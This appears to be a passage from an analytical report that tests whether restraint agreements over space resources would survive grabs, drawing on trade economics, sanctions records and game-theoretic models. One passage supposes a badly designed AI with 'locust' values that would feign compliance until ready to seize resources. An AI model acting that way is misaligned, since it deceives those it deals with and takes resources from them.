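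In the constraint for lasting gains, the delay enters as δ^k. For a power that discounts the future by one part in a million each year, a punishment two million years away has only about 14% of the weight of an immediate one, while one four years away has almost full weight. Forethought's argument is therefore strong for disputes between galaxies but weak for the first launch from the solar system, where news travels in minutes or hours. Slow punishment between galaxies still makes the first launch more tempting, because a power whose probes had escaped would have little to fear from anyone for a very long time.

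Chasing violators might not help either. In a 1998 email exchange about his paper, Hanson considered "sooners" who slip ahead of the main wave of colonists, breaking a rule meant to slow the wave. He estimated that the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

Within the solar system, the response lag depends mainly on whether a builder can hide. If the others have a chance q of discovering the breach in each period, and the punishment starts one period after they do, then the δ^k in the constraint becomes

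δq/(1−δ(1−q))

For a power with a δ of 0.99, a 1 in 10 chance of discovery each year leaves the threat with 91% of its full weight. A 1 in 100 chance leaves it with 50%, and a 1 in 1,000 chance with 9%. So even fairly poor surveillance preserves most of the threat, though the threat can never deter a power when g is greater than L.

Some people who work on security and verification argue that this chance should rise with the size of the breach. A large operation leaves more traces, and everyone who takes part could expose it. If each participant independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, a project with ten people has a 1% chance of a leak, while a project with a thousand has a 63% chance. On this view, small violations may go unnoticed, but the most important ones probably won't.

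This is encouraging for the agreement, but a grab in space might be an exception. Advanced AI could let a handful of people run an enormous project, leaving few who could leak it. A large prize also doesn't mean that the breach is easy to see when it begins. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm starts with a single square kilometre of solar panels. If the other powers noticed it only at a thousandth of its final size, and then had to start their own from one square kilometre, they would be 45 doublings behind.

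## Valuing cooperation, and whether others would withhold it

When withheld cooperation is the only punishment, the punishment loss L is roughly c − a, the amount a power gains by dealing with the others. This loss may be too small to deter a power that would become enormously rich from a grab, and the others may be unwilling to impose it.

They could withhold several kinds of cooperation:

- goods and services, from raw materials to specialised machines
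- knowledge, such as scientific results, designs and software
- joint projects, including common defences against dangers that threaten everyone
- recognition of claims, meaning that others accept the power as the rightful owner of what it holds
- moral trade, in which each side serves the other's values where it can do so cheaply

Economists have good estimates only for goods and services.

### What large economies gain from trade

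Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in many standard models, a country's gains from trade depend on just two numbers. One is λ, the share of its spending that goes on domestic goods. The other is the trade elasticity ε, which measures how readily buyers switch to home products when foreign ones become dearer. A country forced into autarky would lose this fraction of its real income:

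1 − λ^(1/ε)

The loss is small if the country buys little from abroad or can easily replace what it buys. In 2000, imports made up 7% of American spending. With ε between 5 and 10, the United States would have lost only 0.7% to 1.4% of its income.

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, reviewed later estimates, which range from 2% to 8% of GDP. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the model. The first three rows apply the formula to an import share of 8%.

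| Model | American loss in autarky |
|---|---|
| One sector, ε = 12 | 0.7% |
| One sector, ε = 5 (the median estimate) | 1.7% |
| One sector, ε = 2 | 4.1% |
| Many sectors | 4.4% |
| Many sectors, with trade in parts and materials | 8.3% |

These are calculations from models, because hardly any country has cut itself off completely. The American trade embargo of the early nineteenth century is a rare exception, and Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare doubt that we can learn much from it about today. They also warn that imports may be much harder to replace once a country has nearly stopped trading, especially if it has no oil or gas. But the loss would probably be largest just after the break and would shrink as workers and capital moved into new industries. A patient power would mostly care about the smaller, long-run loss.

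Even the highest estimate, a loss of 8.3% of income, is tiny compared with the prize. If a power has a tenth of Earth's sunlight and its income rises in proportion to its energy, it would need about 9% more energy to make up for that loss, or roughly four trillionths of the Sun's output.

By the same formula, with ε at 5, trade could deter a billionfold gain only if the power spent all but one part in 10⁴⁵ of its income on foreign goods. If it imported as little as the United States does, ε would have to be about 0.004, which means that almost nothing made at home could replace the imports. The formula can't be trusted this far outside the data, but it does suggest that trade could deter a large grab only if it included things for which the power had no substitute.

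### What would still be worth trading for

AI that could make anything at home would probably reduce the gains from trade further. Countries trade partly because their skills and know-how differ, and AI systems that anyone can copy would remove much of that difference. If that raised ε to 50 and the import share stayed the same, the American loss would be less than 0.2%. Countries also trade because some industries need a huge market to be efficient, but a power with much of the Sun's output could build those industries for itself. Some raw materials might stay scarce, at least until it could mine more of the solar system.

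A cheat that the other powers cut off would keep everything it had already learned and lose only their future results. Those results look harder to replace than other benefits of cooperation, since a discovery made by one power can help everyone. But if ten equal powers had been pooling their research, the cheat would need about ten times its old computing power to do all of it alone, and a grab could provide vastly more than that. It still couldn't replace data that only the others could collect, or perhaps ideas that its own researchers wouldn't think of.

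Much the same is true of joint projects. A power with enough energy can build a large telescope without partners, but it needs them if the project consists of everyone agreeing to something, such as a ban on experiments that could destroy the galaxy. The others probably wouldn't want to withhold that kind of cooperation, because the experiments would endanger them too.

The benefits of cooperation that survive best are those whose value depends on who provides them. AI might reproduce a city exactly, but it can't give the AI's owner the consent of the people who live in the original. A power might also care about its citizens' relatives abroad, access to the places where its religion began, or being a respected member of a community of nations. Recognition of its claims is another such benefit, and the other powers would lose almost nothing by withholding it, so their threat to do so is credible.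 But a power that can defend its claims against everyone doesn't need recognition to use what it holds, so it would mind the loss only if it cared about legitimacy for its own sake or wanted to trade claims later.

### The borrower who no longer needs a bank

Economists faced a similar problem in explaining why governments repay foreign debts, since creditors can do little to force them. One common answer was that a government that defaults can't borrow again. In *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) showed that this threat alone can't support any lending if the borrower can invest what it would otherwise have repaid.

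Suppose a country's income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. It borrows 20 in every bad year at 10% interest and repays 22 in the good year that follows. This lets it spend 100 in bad years and 98 in good ones. Then, one good year, it keeps the 22 instead of repaying it. It deposits 18.2 of this abroad, also at 10%, which gives it 20 to spend in the next bad year. It can still spend 100 in bad years, but it now has 101.8 to spend in good ones. If it makes the same deposit every good year, it never needs to borrow again and has 3.8 more to spend in each good year than it did when it was repaying loans. Lenders who foresee this won't lend to it.

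Bulow and Rogoff's proof also covers incomes that vary at random. In that case, the country buys insurance in advance instead of making deposits as in the example. Their result still allows for some government borrowing, because creditors who can seize a defaulter's assets or obstruct its trade can enforce some repayment.

Other economists questioned how easily a defaulter could invest its money. Kletzer and Wright (2000), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, pointed out that foreign banks and insurers might break their promises too. The defaulter may then have no safe place to save, so losing credit can be a real punishment. Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, argued that a default can also ruin a government's reputation in its other dealings. The government may repay to protect those dealings, even if keeping its access to credit wouldn't be enough reason to.

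A power that seizes resources is in an even stronger position than Bulow and Rogoff's borrower. Its loot is itself an investment that yields a return every year, and it doesn't need an honest bank to hold a swarm that it can defend itself. So Kletzer and Wright's reply doesn't help the others much. Cole and Kehoe's reply might, because a power that seized the Sun's output after promising to leave it alone would have trouble getting anyone to believe its next promise. But this matters only if the power still wants something it can't get without promises. Bulow and Rogoff's argument works because money can replace credit, so it doesn't apply to anything the power can't buy with its loot.

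### When diminishing returns help

Diminishing returns don't help sustain the agreement if trade and loot provide the same thing, even though a billion times as much energy surely isn't a billion times as good. Suppose a power has 100 units of resources while it keeps the agreement and 92 in autarky. A grab that brings in another 9 leaves it with 101. If the others respond at once, only the totals matter, so the power prefers 101 to 100 however little it values one more unit.

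Diminishing returns do matter if the others can withhold something that no amount of loot would buy. Let u(R) be the value a power gets in each period from resources R, and w the value of what only the others can provide. If they respond at once and never relent, the power keeps the agreement if

u(R + loot) − u(R) ≤ w

The left side depends on how much the power values extra resources. The next table shows how large w must be to deter a grab that would multiply the power's resources by a billion.

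| How the power values resources | What w must be worth in every period |
|---|---|
| In proportion to their amount | A billion times what its present resources are worth |
| Each doubling is worth the same | 30 doublings |
| Up to a ceiling, and it is already 90% of the way there | A ninth of what its present resources are worth |

A power in the last row is nearly satiated, so it has little reason to break the agreement. Even fairly modest benefits, such as friendly relations or the respect of its neighbours, could be enough to make it comply.

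Human wants might often have such a ceiling. People with excellent health, long lives and a comfortable home may not care much about a second galaxy. But the ceiling must apply to whoever decides whether to launch, and to everything they care about. If a government put even 1% of its weight on an aim with no ceiling, such as creating as many happy lives as possible, a billionfold increase in resources would be worth about ten million times as much to it as its present resources.

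### Moral trade

Moral trade could still be valuable to a power whose values have no upper limit. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of a vegetarian and someone who believes people should give more to the poor. The vegetarian agrees to donate, the other agrees to stop eating meat, and each thinks the world is better for it.

Powers dividing up space could also gain from cooperating, on a vast scale. Suppose A and B would each get half of the Sun's output once the waiting ended, and each wants as much energy as possible to go towards its own aim. Working separately, each achieves 50% of what it could with the whole Sun. But if they find a way of using energy that serves both aims 80% as well as a dedicated use would, and both adopt it everywhere, each achieves 80%. Each would gain much more from this than the United States gains from trade.

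In the earlier model of a race with one rival and a doubling time of eight months, a year's head start gave A, the first mover, 74% of the Sun. If B then refused ever to deal with A again, A would end up with less than the 80% it could have had by keeping its promise, so the threat of refusal would deter a grab. With a four-year head start, A would get 98%, and the threat would fail. Moral trade is valuable to A only because B controls resources that A cares about, so threatening to withhold it deters least when a grab would leave B with almost nothing.

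The value of cooperation also depends on whether the parties can check what they are getting. In Forethought's example of trade between galaxies, Andy has promised to run copies of Earl, but would rather use his computers for hedonium, meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. From a distance, the two kinds of computer would look about the same. Within one solar system, inspectors could visit, though they would still have to work out what the computers were doing.

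Powers with locust values, which care only about acquiring and consuming resources, are the worst case for moral trade. A power that wants to build as many paperclips as it can would gain from an agreement to slow down a race that burned half the galaxy for fuel, because it wants that matter for paperclips, whereas a locust is happy to burn it. B also couldn't do anything with its own resources that a locust would value, apart from handing them over.

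So withholding cooperation can hurt a locust only by slowing its growth. Once the locust can make its own machines, L is close to zero, and even a small grab is worthwhile. A country with millions of citizens is unlikely to have such narrow values, but a badly designed AI might. The other powers might not recognize a locust in time, because one that still needed imports would have an incentive to sign the agreement and keep it until it was ready to launch.

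### A rich partner is hard to refuse

Even if cooperation is worth a lot to a power, a successful grab would give the others a strong reason to keep trading with it. On Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's figures, autarky would cost Belgium 7.7% of its income, over four times the American loss on the same formula, because a small economy depends more on trade. After a grab, the rest of the world's economy could be far smaller relative to the grabber's than Belgium's is relative to that of the United States.

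Suppose purchases from the others could make up only a billionth of the grabber's spending. With ε at 5, an embargo would reduce the grabber's income by about one part in five billion. It would reduce the others' income by 37% if they would otherwise have spent 90% of that income on the grabber's cheap goods.

The moral trade example has the same problem. If B refuses to deal after A has seized 74% of the Sun, A gets 74% instead of 80%, but B gets 26% instead of 80%, so B gives up 54 percentage points to make A lose 6. A could offer to put part of the Sun's output toward the use that serves both aims and the rest toward A's aim alone. B is better off accepting any offer that gives it more than 26%, and the most one-sided of these deals would leave A with about 93%. Even a deal halfway between that and full sharing would give A 87%, more than it would have had by keeping its promise. If A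 expects B to bargain like this, the prospect of losing the trade no longer deters A from the grab.

Farrell and Maskin's point about renegotiation applies even to the trigger strategy in the opening section's prisoner's dilemma. Once both powers are grabbing and getting 1 each, either could suggest starting again, and both would agree because each would then get 3. A power that expects this won't be deterred from cheating by the threat of punishment. A punishment can withstand renegotiation only if the parties have no other available plan that they would all prefer.

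Some punishments meet this condition. In one, the cheat does penance by holding back for one period while the other power grabs. The cheat gets 0 and the punisher gets 5 for that period, then both go back to 3. The punisher does not want to cancel the penance, because it does better than under normal cooperation. The cheat accepts because refusing would only delay the return to normal. In this game, a single period of penance deters cheating if δ is at least two thirds, compared with a half for permanent punishment.

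In a restraint agreement, the penance might be a yearly payment from the loot. Nobody could force the grabber to pay, so the most it would agree to is what dealing with the others is worth to it. If the others insisted on nearly the full amount, they would do well out of the punishment and the grabber would be little better off than in autarky. But they might settle for less. If they accept a fraction f of that amount, and dealing with them is worth as much to the grabber as before, the constraint for a lasting gain becomes

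g ≤ δ^k·f·L

If L is 2 and the response is immediate, a settlement for half deters gains of up to 1 per period, and a settlement for a tenth deters gains of up to 0.2. The tester therefore has to judge how well the others would bargain with a power that had become much richer than them and could easily wait.

### Holding an embargo together

The others also have to stick together. Suppose nine powers are refusing to trade with a grabber. The first to give in can sell it things that nobody else will supply, and can charge a high price for them. Holding firm might discourage the next grab, but all nine share that benefit, so each would prefer to leave the refusing to the other eight. And if the first grab took most of what was worth having, there may be no later grabs to discourage.

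Barrett (1994) analysed this kind of problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* by asking how many countries would join a treaty to reduce pollution if each could leave whenever that suited it. A treaty could attract many members when cooperation gained them little more than acting separately, but only a few countries would stay in when there was a lot to gain. He found much the same in a repeated game in which the parties could renegotiate.

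In a simple model of this type, ten countries each gain 1 from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and a country that cuts q units pays q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, while each member of a treaty cuts as many units as the treaty has members.

| Treaty members | Payoff to each member | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

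Without a treaty, each country gets 9.5. If all ten joined, each would get 50, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine stayed. The largest treaty that no member wants to leave has three members, and it achieves only about 12% of the possible gain.

This treaty's members can respond to a deserter only by cutting their own pollution less. Powers running an embargo could do more, since they could also stop trading with anyone who dealt with the grabber. That would work well if the remaining eight had more to offer than the grabber, but after a large grab they almost certainly wouldn't.

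### How often sanctions work

Governments have often tried withholding trade. Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000 and counted 34% as at least partly successful. The success rate was 51% when the aim was a modest change in policy and 21% when the aim was to disrupt a military adventure. Disrupting a military adventure is probably the closest equivalent to making a power give up what it has seized.

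These figures depend on difficult judgements. Hufbauer and colleagues gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctions were meant to achieve and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier edition of the data. He accepted only five of its 40 successes in 115 cases. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and found that the target had never given in in another eight. He classed six as ordinary trade disputes and three as too unclear to judge.

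Kimberly Elliott (1998), who co-wrote the book, replied in *The Sanctions Glass* that Pape was asking whether sanctions could succeed on their own, while the book asked whether they had helped. Both questions are reasonable, but Pape's is closer to the one here, because in the case being tested the others cannot combine their sanctions with force.

However, both counts may make the threat look weaker than it is. Sanctions aren't imposed when the threat of them works, so the most effective threats don't appear in a list of sanctions. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) found that many American attempts at economic pressure ended before any sanctions began, and that these produced larger concessions than the attempts that led to sanctions. A restraint agreement depends on this kind of threat. The punishment doesn't need to change a cheat's mind afterwards, as long as the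 prospect of it was bad enough to deter cheating beforehand.

Countries sometimes keep up sanctions for a very long time. The American embargo on Cuba has lasted more than sixty years without bringing down Cuba's government, but the United States loses very little by not trading with Cuba. After a grab, the economy under embargo would be the larger one, so others would lose more by refusing to trade with it.

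### The seabed: a commons without an enforcer

Countries are now finding out how others respond when a large power decides to license mining in a commons by itself. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the deep seabed beyond national borders is the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which has 171 member states plus the European Union, controls mining there. According to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), the ISA has issued exploration contracts but has never authorised commercial mining, because its members are still negotiating the rules. In effect, they have agreed to leave the minerals alone until they decide how to share the benefits and protect the sea floor.

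The United States isn't a member. In April 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining, including in international waters. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued a rule letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time, under a 1980 American law. The next day, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences in the same region.

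The area partly overlaps with areas where two of The Metals Company's other subsidiaries hold ISA exploration contracts. This gave the ISA something to withhold, and the ISA opened an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. The inquiry was largely a response to the company's attempt to mine under American law, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026).

The two subsidiaries took the ISA to an international tribunal, and both sides welcomed parts of its July 2026 orders. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) emphasises that the judges told the ISA to respect the subsidiaries' right to due process. Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* reports that the company had failed to block the inquiry, which could now go ahead.

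Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that two days after the orders, the ISA's council extended the contract of one of the subsidiaries by five years, preserving its exclusive right to explore its part of the seabed. The ISA had found that the subsidiary met all the criteria for renewal, and governments insisted that renewal was "not a sign of approval". They may have had little choice under their own rules. Even so, the company kept its place in the international system while it prepared to mine outside it.

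The ISA's members unanimously reaffirmed that only the ISA may regulate mining in the area, and they discussed asking the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the convention, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). More than 45 countries now support a moratorium, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). Meanwhile, Japan, an ISA member, has strengthened its cooperation with the United States on critical minerals. Greenpeace (2026) has urged governments to stop their nationals from taking part in mining outside the convention, and names Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company that has agreed to provide the technology. Stopping Allseas would count as withholding cooperation under the test, and it could hurt The Metals Company's American subsidiary, which relies on Allseas's equipment.

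By early November 2026, NOAA hadn't issued a permit for commercial mining. The Metals Company expected a decision by mid-December, but only on whether to certify its application (Boursorama, *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*). NOAA would then have to publish an environmental study and invite comments before deciding on the permit itself (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). The company hopes that the process will end by March 2027. An industry newsletter, amandavandyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, reports that a senior NOAA official has promised a first commercial permit within a year. Conservation groups are suing over the certification of a separate exploration application by the same company (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges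 Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

The response so far looks weak, but this is a mild case. The United States never joined the convention, so it isn't breaking a promise, as a party violating a restraint agreement would be, and nobody has yet mined commercially under an American permit. If mining began, other countries could withhold more by refusing to buy the metal or penalising companies that helped produce it. But they would have to do this to the United States over some nickel and cobalt, while still wanting to trade with it in everything else.

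## Running the full test with numbers

A power deciding whether to launch compares what it could take now with what the agreement would give it later, and then considers what cooperation it would lose. A full test needs all of this in one inequality. The simplest model has two equal powers and these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Yield of each power's present economy, with trade | 1 per period |
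| Yield of the contested resources (R) | 10⁹ per period, roughly the Sun's output compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| Loss from withheld trade (L) | 0.05 per period, within the range of estimates for the United States |
| Share the agreement promises each power (s) | 0.5, after a wait of T periods |
| Share a grabber ends up with (φ) | Unknown |

The model and the results calculated from it are this report's own. In this section, s means the promised share, whereas earlier it meant the loss from being the only one to hold back.

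The share φ is the hardest input to estimate. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), it's an open question whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. It might get only 60%, especially if its rivals saw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy, or far more if moving first brings a large advantage. It's therefore easier to treat φ as unknown and solve for the largest value at which the agreement still holds.

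### The combined condition

A power that keeps the agreement gets 1 in every period, plus sR in every period once the wait is over. That is worth

(1 + δ^T·sR)/(1−δ)

A grabber gets 1 + φR in every period and loses L per period once the other power responds, k periods later. That is worth

(1 + φR − δ^k·L)/(1−δ)

The power therefore keeps the agreement if

φR − δ^T·sR ≤ δ^k·L

This is the constraint for a lasting gain, with g written out as the difference between a share now and a share later. The model ignores the decades needed to build the collectors. A loyal power would need the same decades after the wait, so the omission affects both sides of the comparison equally.

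The most similar published condition is in *War as a Commitment Problem*, where Powell (2006) studies two states dividing a stream of benefits. Either state can use force to lock in an expected share, but doing so destroys part of the stream. A state that wants peace must promise its rival at least as much as the rival could lock in, and the rival must believe it. In a restraint agreement, a power can lock in φR minus the punishment, and the promise is worth δ^T·sR.

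### Four cases

The table gives the largest φ at which restraint survives under four sets of assumptions. The last column uses the earlier formula for the first mover's share, with a doubling time of eight months, to calculate the head start that would give the grabber that share.

| Case | Assumptions | Largest φ | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trade alone | Waiting costs nothing | 0.50000000005 | 6 thousandths of a second |
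| 2. Cooperation grows with the prize | Waiting costs nothing, and cooperation adds 5% to whatever each power finally holds | 0.525 | 5 weeks |
| 3. A long wait | δ is 0.999999 a year and the wait is 10,000 years | 0.495 | None |
| 4. A wasteful race | As in case 3, and a race destroys 10% of the prize | 0.495 (an advantage of 4.5 percentage points) | 10 weeks |

With trade alone, the condition reduces to (φ − s)R ≤ L. The loss of trade can therefore offset an advantage of at most 0.05 divided by a billion, or 5 in 100 billion, so a grab that brought even slightly more than half would be worthwhile. A harsher embargo hardly helps. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. If that loss were permanent, it would offset an advantage of 7 in 10 billion. Losing a country's entire present economy would offset one in a billion.

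The assumption that the power loses nothing by waiting is also very demanding here. Even if a grab brought exactly half of the prize, the power would launch as soon as it stood to lose more than one ten-billionth of its share by waiting. By Ord's figures, a year's delay puts about twice that fraction of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and the Sun loses a similar fraction of its remaining light. The power would therefore lose as much from six months of waiting as from the embargo.

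These results agree with Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which considers a deal between the United States and China to share future resources. Sanctions and reputational damage often help enforce international agreements, but Forethought argues that they don't matter to a power that could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the agreement.

In the second case, cooperation is still worth 5%, but 5% of half a billion is 25 million per period, which is 500 million times the loss in the first case. Restraint now survives if φ is no more than 1.05 × 0.5, or 0.525. Changing the 5% to 2% or 8% moves this limit only to 0.51 or 0.54. So anyone running the test should check whether the value of cooperation grows with the prize before refining the exact percentage.

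Trade in ordinary goods probably wouldn't grow like this, for the reasons given in the section on cooperation, but moral trade might. In the earlier example, moral trade added 60% to what each power achieved, which was enough to deter a grab of 74%. With a gain of only 5%, a five-week head start is enough to make the grab worthwhile.

The limit of 0.525 also assumes that the other power keeps refusing to cooperate. If that power later agreed to terms that gave the grabber half the usual benefit, the limit would fall to about 0.512. If it resumed full cooperation, the limit would be 0.5, and the threat would deter nothing.

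In the third case, a payoff 10,000 years away has 99% of the weight of a payoff today. Waiting therefore reduces the power's payoff by about 1% of its share, or 5 million per period, while the embargo still reduces it by 0.05. The power would grab even if it expected to end up with slightly less than half. The galaxies lost during the wait matter little here, since a 10,000-year delay loses only about 2 in a million.

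If the gains from cooperation grew with the prize, they could justify a long wait. If cooperation added 5% to the prize's value, a power with this discount factor would wait up to 49,000 years for half rather than take half now. The limit would be 49 years with a δ of 0.999 and less than five with a δ of 0.99.

In the fourth case, the two powers would each get 45% of the original prize if they raced and tied. If nothing were lost by waiting, restraint would survive as long as moving first added no more than 5 percentage points. The 10,000-year wait lowers that limit by half a point, to 4.5.

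*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory, describes a similar comparison. Two sides with equal shares can live in peace or attack, and whoever attacks first has a better chance of winning everything. If their payoffs are proportional to what they hold, a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent only when the advantage of striking first is greater than the loss from attacking.

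The waste helps because it is permanent. In the model of a declining state described earlier, war had a fixed, one-time cost, and a very patient state would fight over any shift in power. In Powell's version, war destroys a lasting share of the benefits. As δ approaches 1, a state fights only if the shift in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share that survives the war, exceeds the share destroyed. If war destroys 10%, the shift has to be more than about 11 percentage points. Greater patience doesn't remove this threshold or raise it further.

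Even together, the favourable assumptions don't protect the agreement from a long head start. Suppose cooperation adds 5% and a race destroys 10%, with the same wait. Restraint then survives an advantage of up to 7 points, but a grabber would gain that much from a head start of less than four months. The race would have to destroy about 30% of the prize to deter a power with a year's head start.

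### What patience does here

Patience affects the two sides of the condition very differently. The next table shows the smallest share a power would take now rather than wait 10,000 years for half, ignoring the small loss of trade. It also shows how heavily the power weighs a punishment that starts four years after a breach.

| δ per year | Smallest share it would take now | Weight of a punishment in four years |
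|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.00002 | 0.996 |
| 0.9999 | 0.18 | 0.9996 |
| 0.99999 | 0.45 | 0.99996 |
| 0.999999 | 0.495 | 0.999996 |

A more patient power loses less by waiting for its agreed share. With a δ of 0.999, it would break the agreement for a fifty-thousandth of the Sun's output, which is still 20,000 times what it has now. With a δ of 0.999999, it would do so only for almost half of the Sun's output. This supports the view that patient civilisations would find a long reflection easier to accept.

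But the last column hardly changes, and even a perfectly patient power compares (φ − s)R with L. If moving first would bring it 74% of the prize, patience can remove the disadvantage of waiting for a 50% share, but the power would still gain 24 percentage points by launching.

### Errors that spoil the test

It is easy to count a lasting gain only once. Suppose cooperation adds 5% and a year's head start brings 74% of the prize. The grabber then gains about 240 million per period and loses 25 million per period in cooperation, so the agreement fails at every δ. A tester who enters the 240 million as a one-time gain will instead get a threshold of 0.91 for δ and wrongly conclude that any reasonably patient power would keep the agreement. A claim that enough patience will always make restraint work is a sign of this error, unless the tester has shown that the gain doesn't last.

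Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, point out that the lasting gain from a war can compound if doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow.

Some tests pass only because they assume a punishment nobody could inflict. The tester can check for this by adding up everything the grabber would have while the other power punished it. Under defence dominance, the grabber would have at least φR plus 0.95, minus the resources it uses for defence. If the test leaves it with less, the tester should explain who could take away what it grabbed. With trade alone, any L above 1 is suspicious, because the power's whole present economy yields only 1. Powell's model has a similar check built in, since no state accepts less than it could lock in for itself.

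Another error is to assume that the rival does nothing after the launch. An estimate of φ close to 1 often comes from calculating how fast one swarm could grow and forgetting that the other power would start building too, which exaggerates how much a grab would gain.

It also hides the danger that both powers will launch out of fear. Suppose moving first in the wasteful race brings an advantage of 3 percentage points. The table shows the value of A's outcome as a share of the original prize, after allowing for the wait.

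| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 49.5% | 42% |
| **A grabs** | 48% | 45% |

The agreement passes the test because A prefers 49.5% to 48%. But if B grabs, A does better by grabbing too, so A should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will hold back too. With an advantage of 1 point, 22% confidence is enough, while an advantage of 4 points requires 89%. A test that considers only a lone grabber would pass all of these agreements without showing how fragile some of them are.

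The remaining error is to treat the promised share as certain. A test that does this keeps s at 0.5 however long the wait is and whoever becomes stronger in the meantime. Suppose each year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agreement collapses and the power gets nothing. If cooperation adds 5%, that risk cancels the whole gain after 49 years. Over a wait of 10,000 years, a yearly chance of about 1 in 200,000 would be enough to cancel it. This risk should reduce s rather than δ, because a power that has already seized and defended its share no longer depends on the agreement.

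The other power's future strength also matters, because nothing would force a power that had grown stronger to keep its earlier promise. The tester should therefore ask what each power could seize on the day the wait ends. If either could still get 74% by moving first, it would be as tempted to break the promise of an equal division then as it is now.

A fixed end date can make this worse. Forethought notes that if both sides expect to renegotiate when a deal expires, the stronger one will get better terms. Both may therefore race to strengthen their bargaining positions before then, which could unravel the original deal.

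An agreement can fail even though both powers would prefer it to a race. Powell shows that since fighting is costly, there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to it. If they can't divide what they want, they could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war and none of the destruction. But the loser of the draw might still choose to fight. Powell compares this to settling a lawsuit by arbitration, which saves money only if the loser can't go to court anyway. Two powers could likewise draw lots for the Sun, but nobody could stop the loser from racing for it anyway.

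### The limits of the model

The model has only two powers. If there were ten, an equal division would give each a tenth of the resources, and cooperation that adds 5% would deter a grab only if the grab would bring less than 10.5%. With a doubling time of eight months, the head start needed to defeat the agreement falls from five weeks with two powers to less than three with ten.

The powers in the model also know everything about each other. Baliga and Sjöström show that a little uncertainty can lead countries that prefer peace to attack. Suppose there is a small chance that the other side would attack whatever happened. A country that only slightly prefers peace may then attack first to avoid being caught unprepared. This makes an attack more likely overall, so countries with a stronger preference for peace start to attack as well. Under certain conditions the process continues until everyone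 attacks, even if truly aggressive countries are extremely rare. One condition is that every country would choose to attack if it were sure of being attacked. A restraint agreement could fail in the same way even if it passes the test.

The assumption that payoffs are proportional to resources can change whether countries prefer an agreement to a gamble. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources and a 50% chance of being left with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. If their payoffs were proportional to resources, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each of them, so they would slightly prefer it. But if each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, and the agreement is far better.

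The same holds for a power that values every doubling of its resources equally, which is another way of describing such a preference. In the model with a 10,000-year wait, suppose a grab would bring either the whole prize or nothing. A power with payoffs proportional to resources would need a 49.5% chance of success to launch, while one that valued every doubling equally would need about 96%.

However, this second power would be more tempted by a safe grab. During the wait, it would live on its present economy, which is about 29 doublings smaller than what half of the prize would give it, and it values each doubling equally. It would rather have 41% of the Sun's output now than 50% in 10,000 years, whereas the power with proportional payoffs would need 49.5% now.

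## Changing the terms when the test fails

If an agreement fails the test, the powers can write a different one. To meet the condition φR − δ^T·sR ≤ δ^k·L, they might change how much a breach brings in, how large and secure the promised share is, how soon the others respond, or how much the response hurts. They could also try to make a grab impossible, which would make the test unnecessary.

### Releasing the resources in small steps

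In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to charity if the other did. Each might cheat once the other had paid. If they split the donation into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith by risking only a small sum, and someone who cheats keeps one instalment but ends the whole arrangement.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002) studied a version of this in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*. Their two players each choose a level of cooperation that they can raise but never lower. A player can punish a cheat only by refusing to raise their own level further, so the best agreement raises both levels gradually. If payoffs change smoothly with cooperation, the players never quite reach the level that would be best for both, however patient they are.

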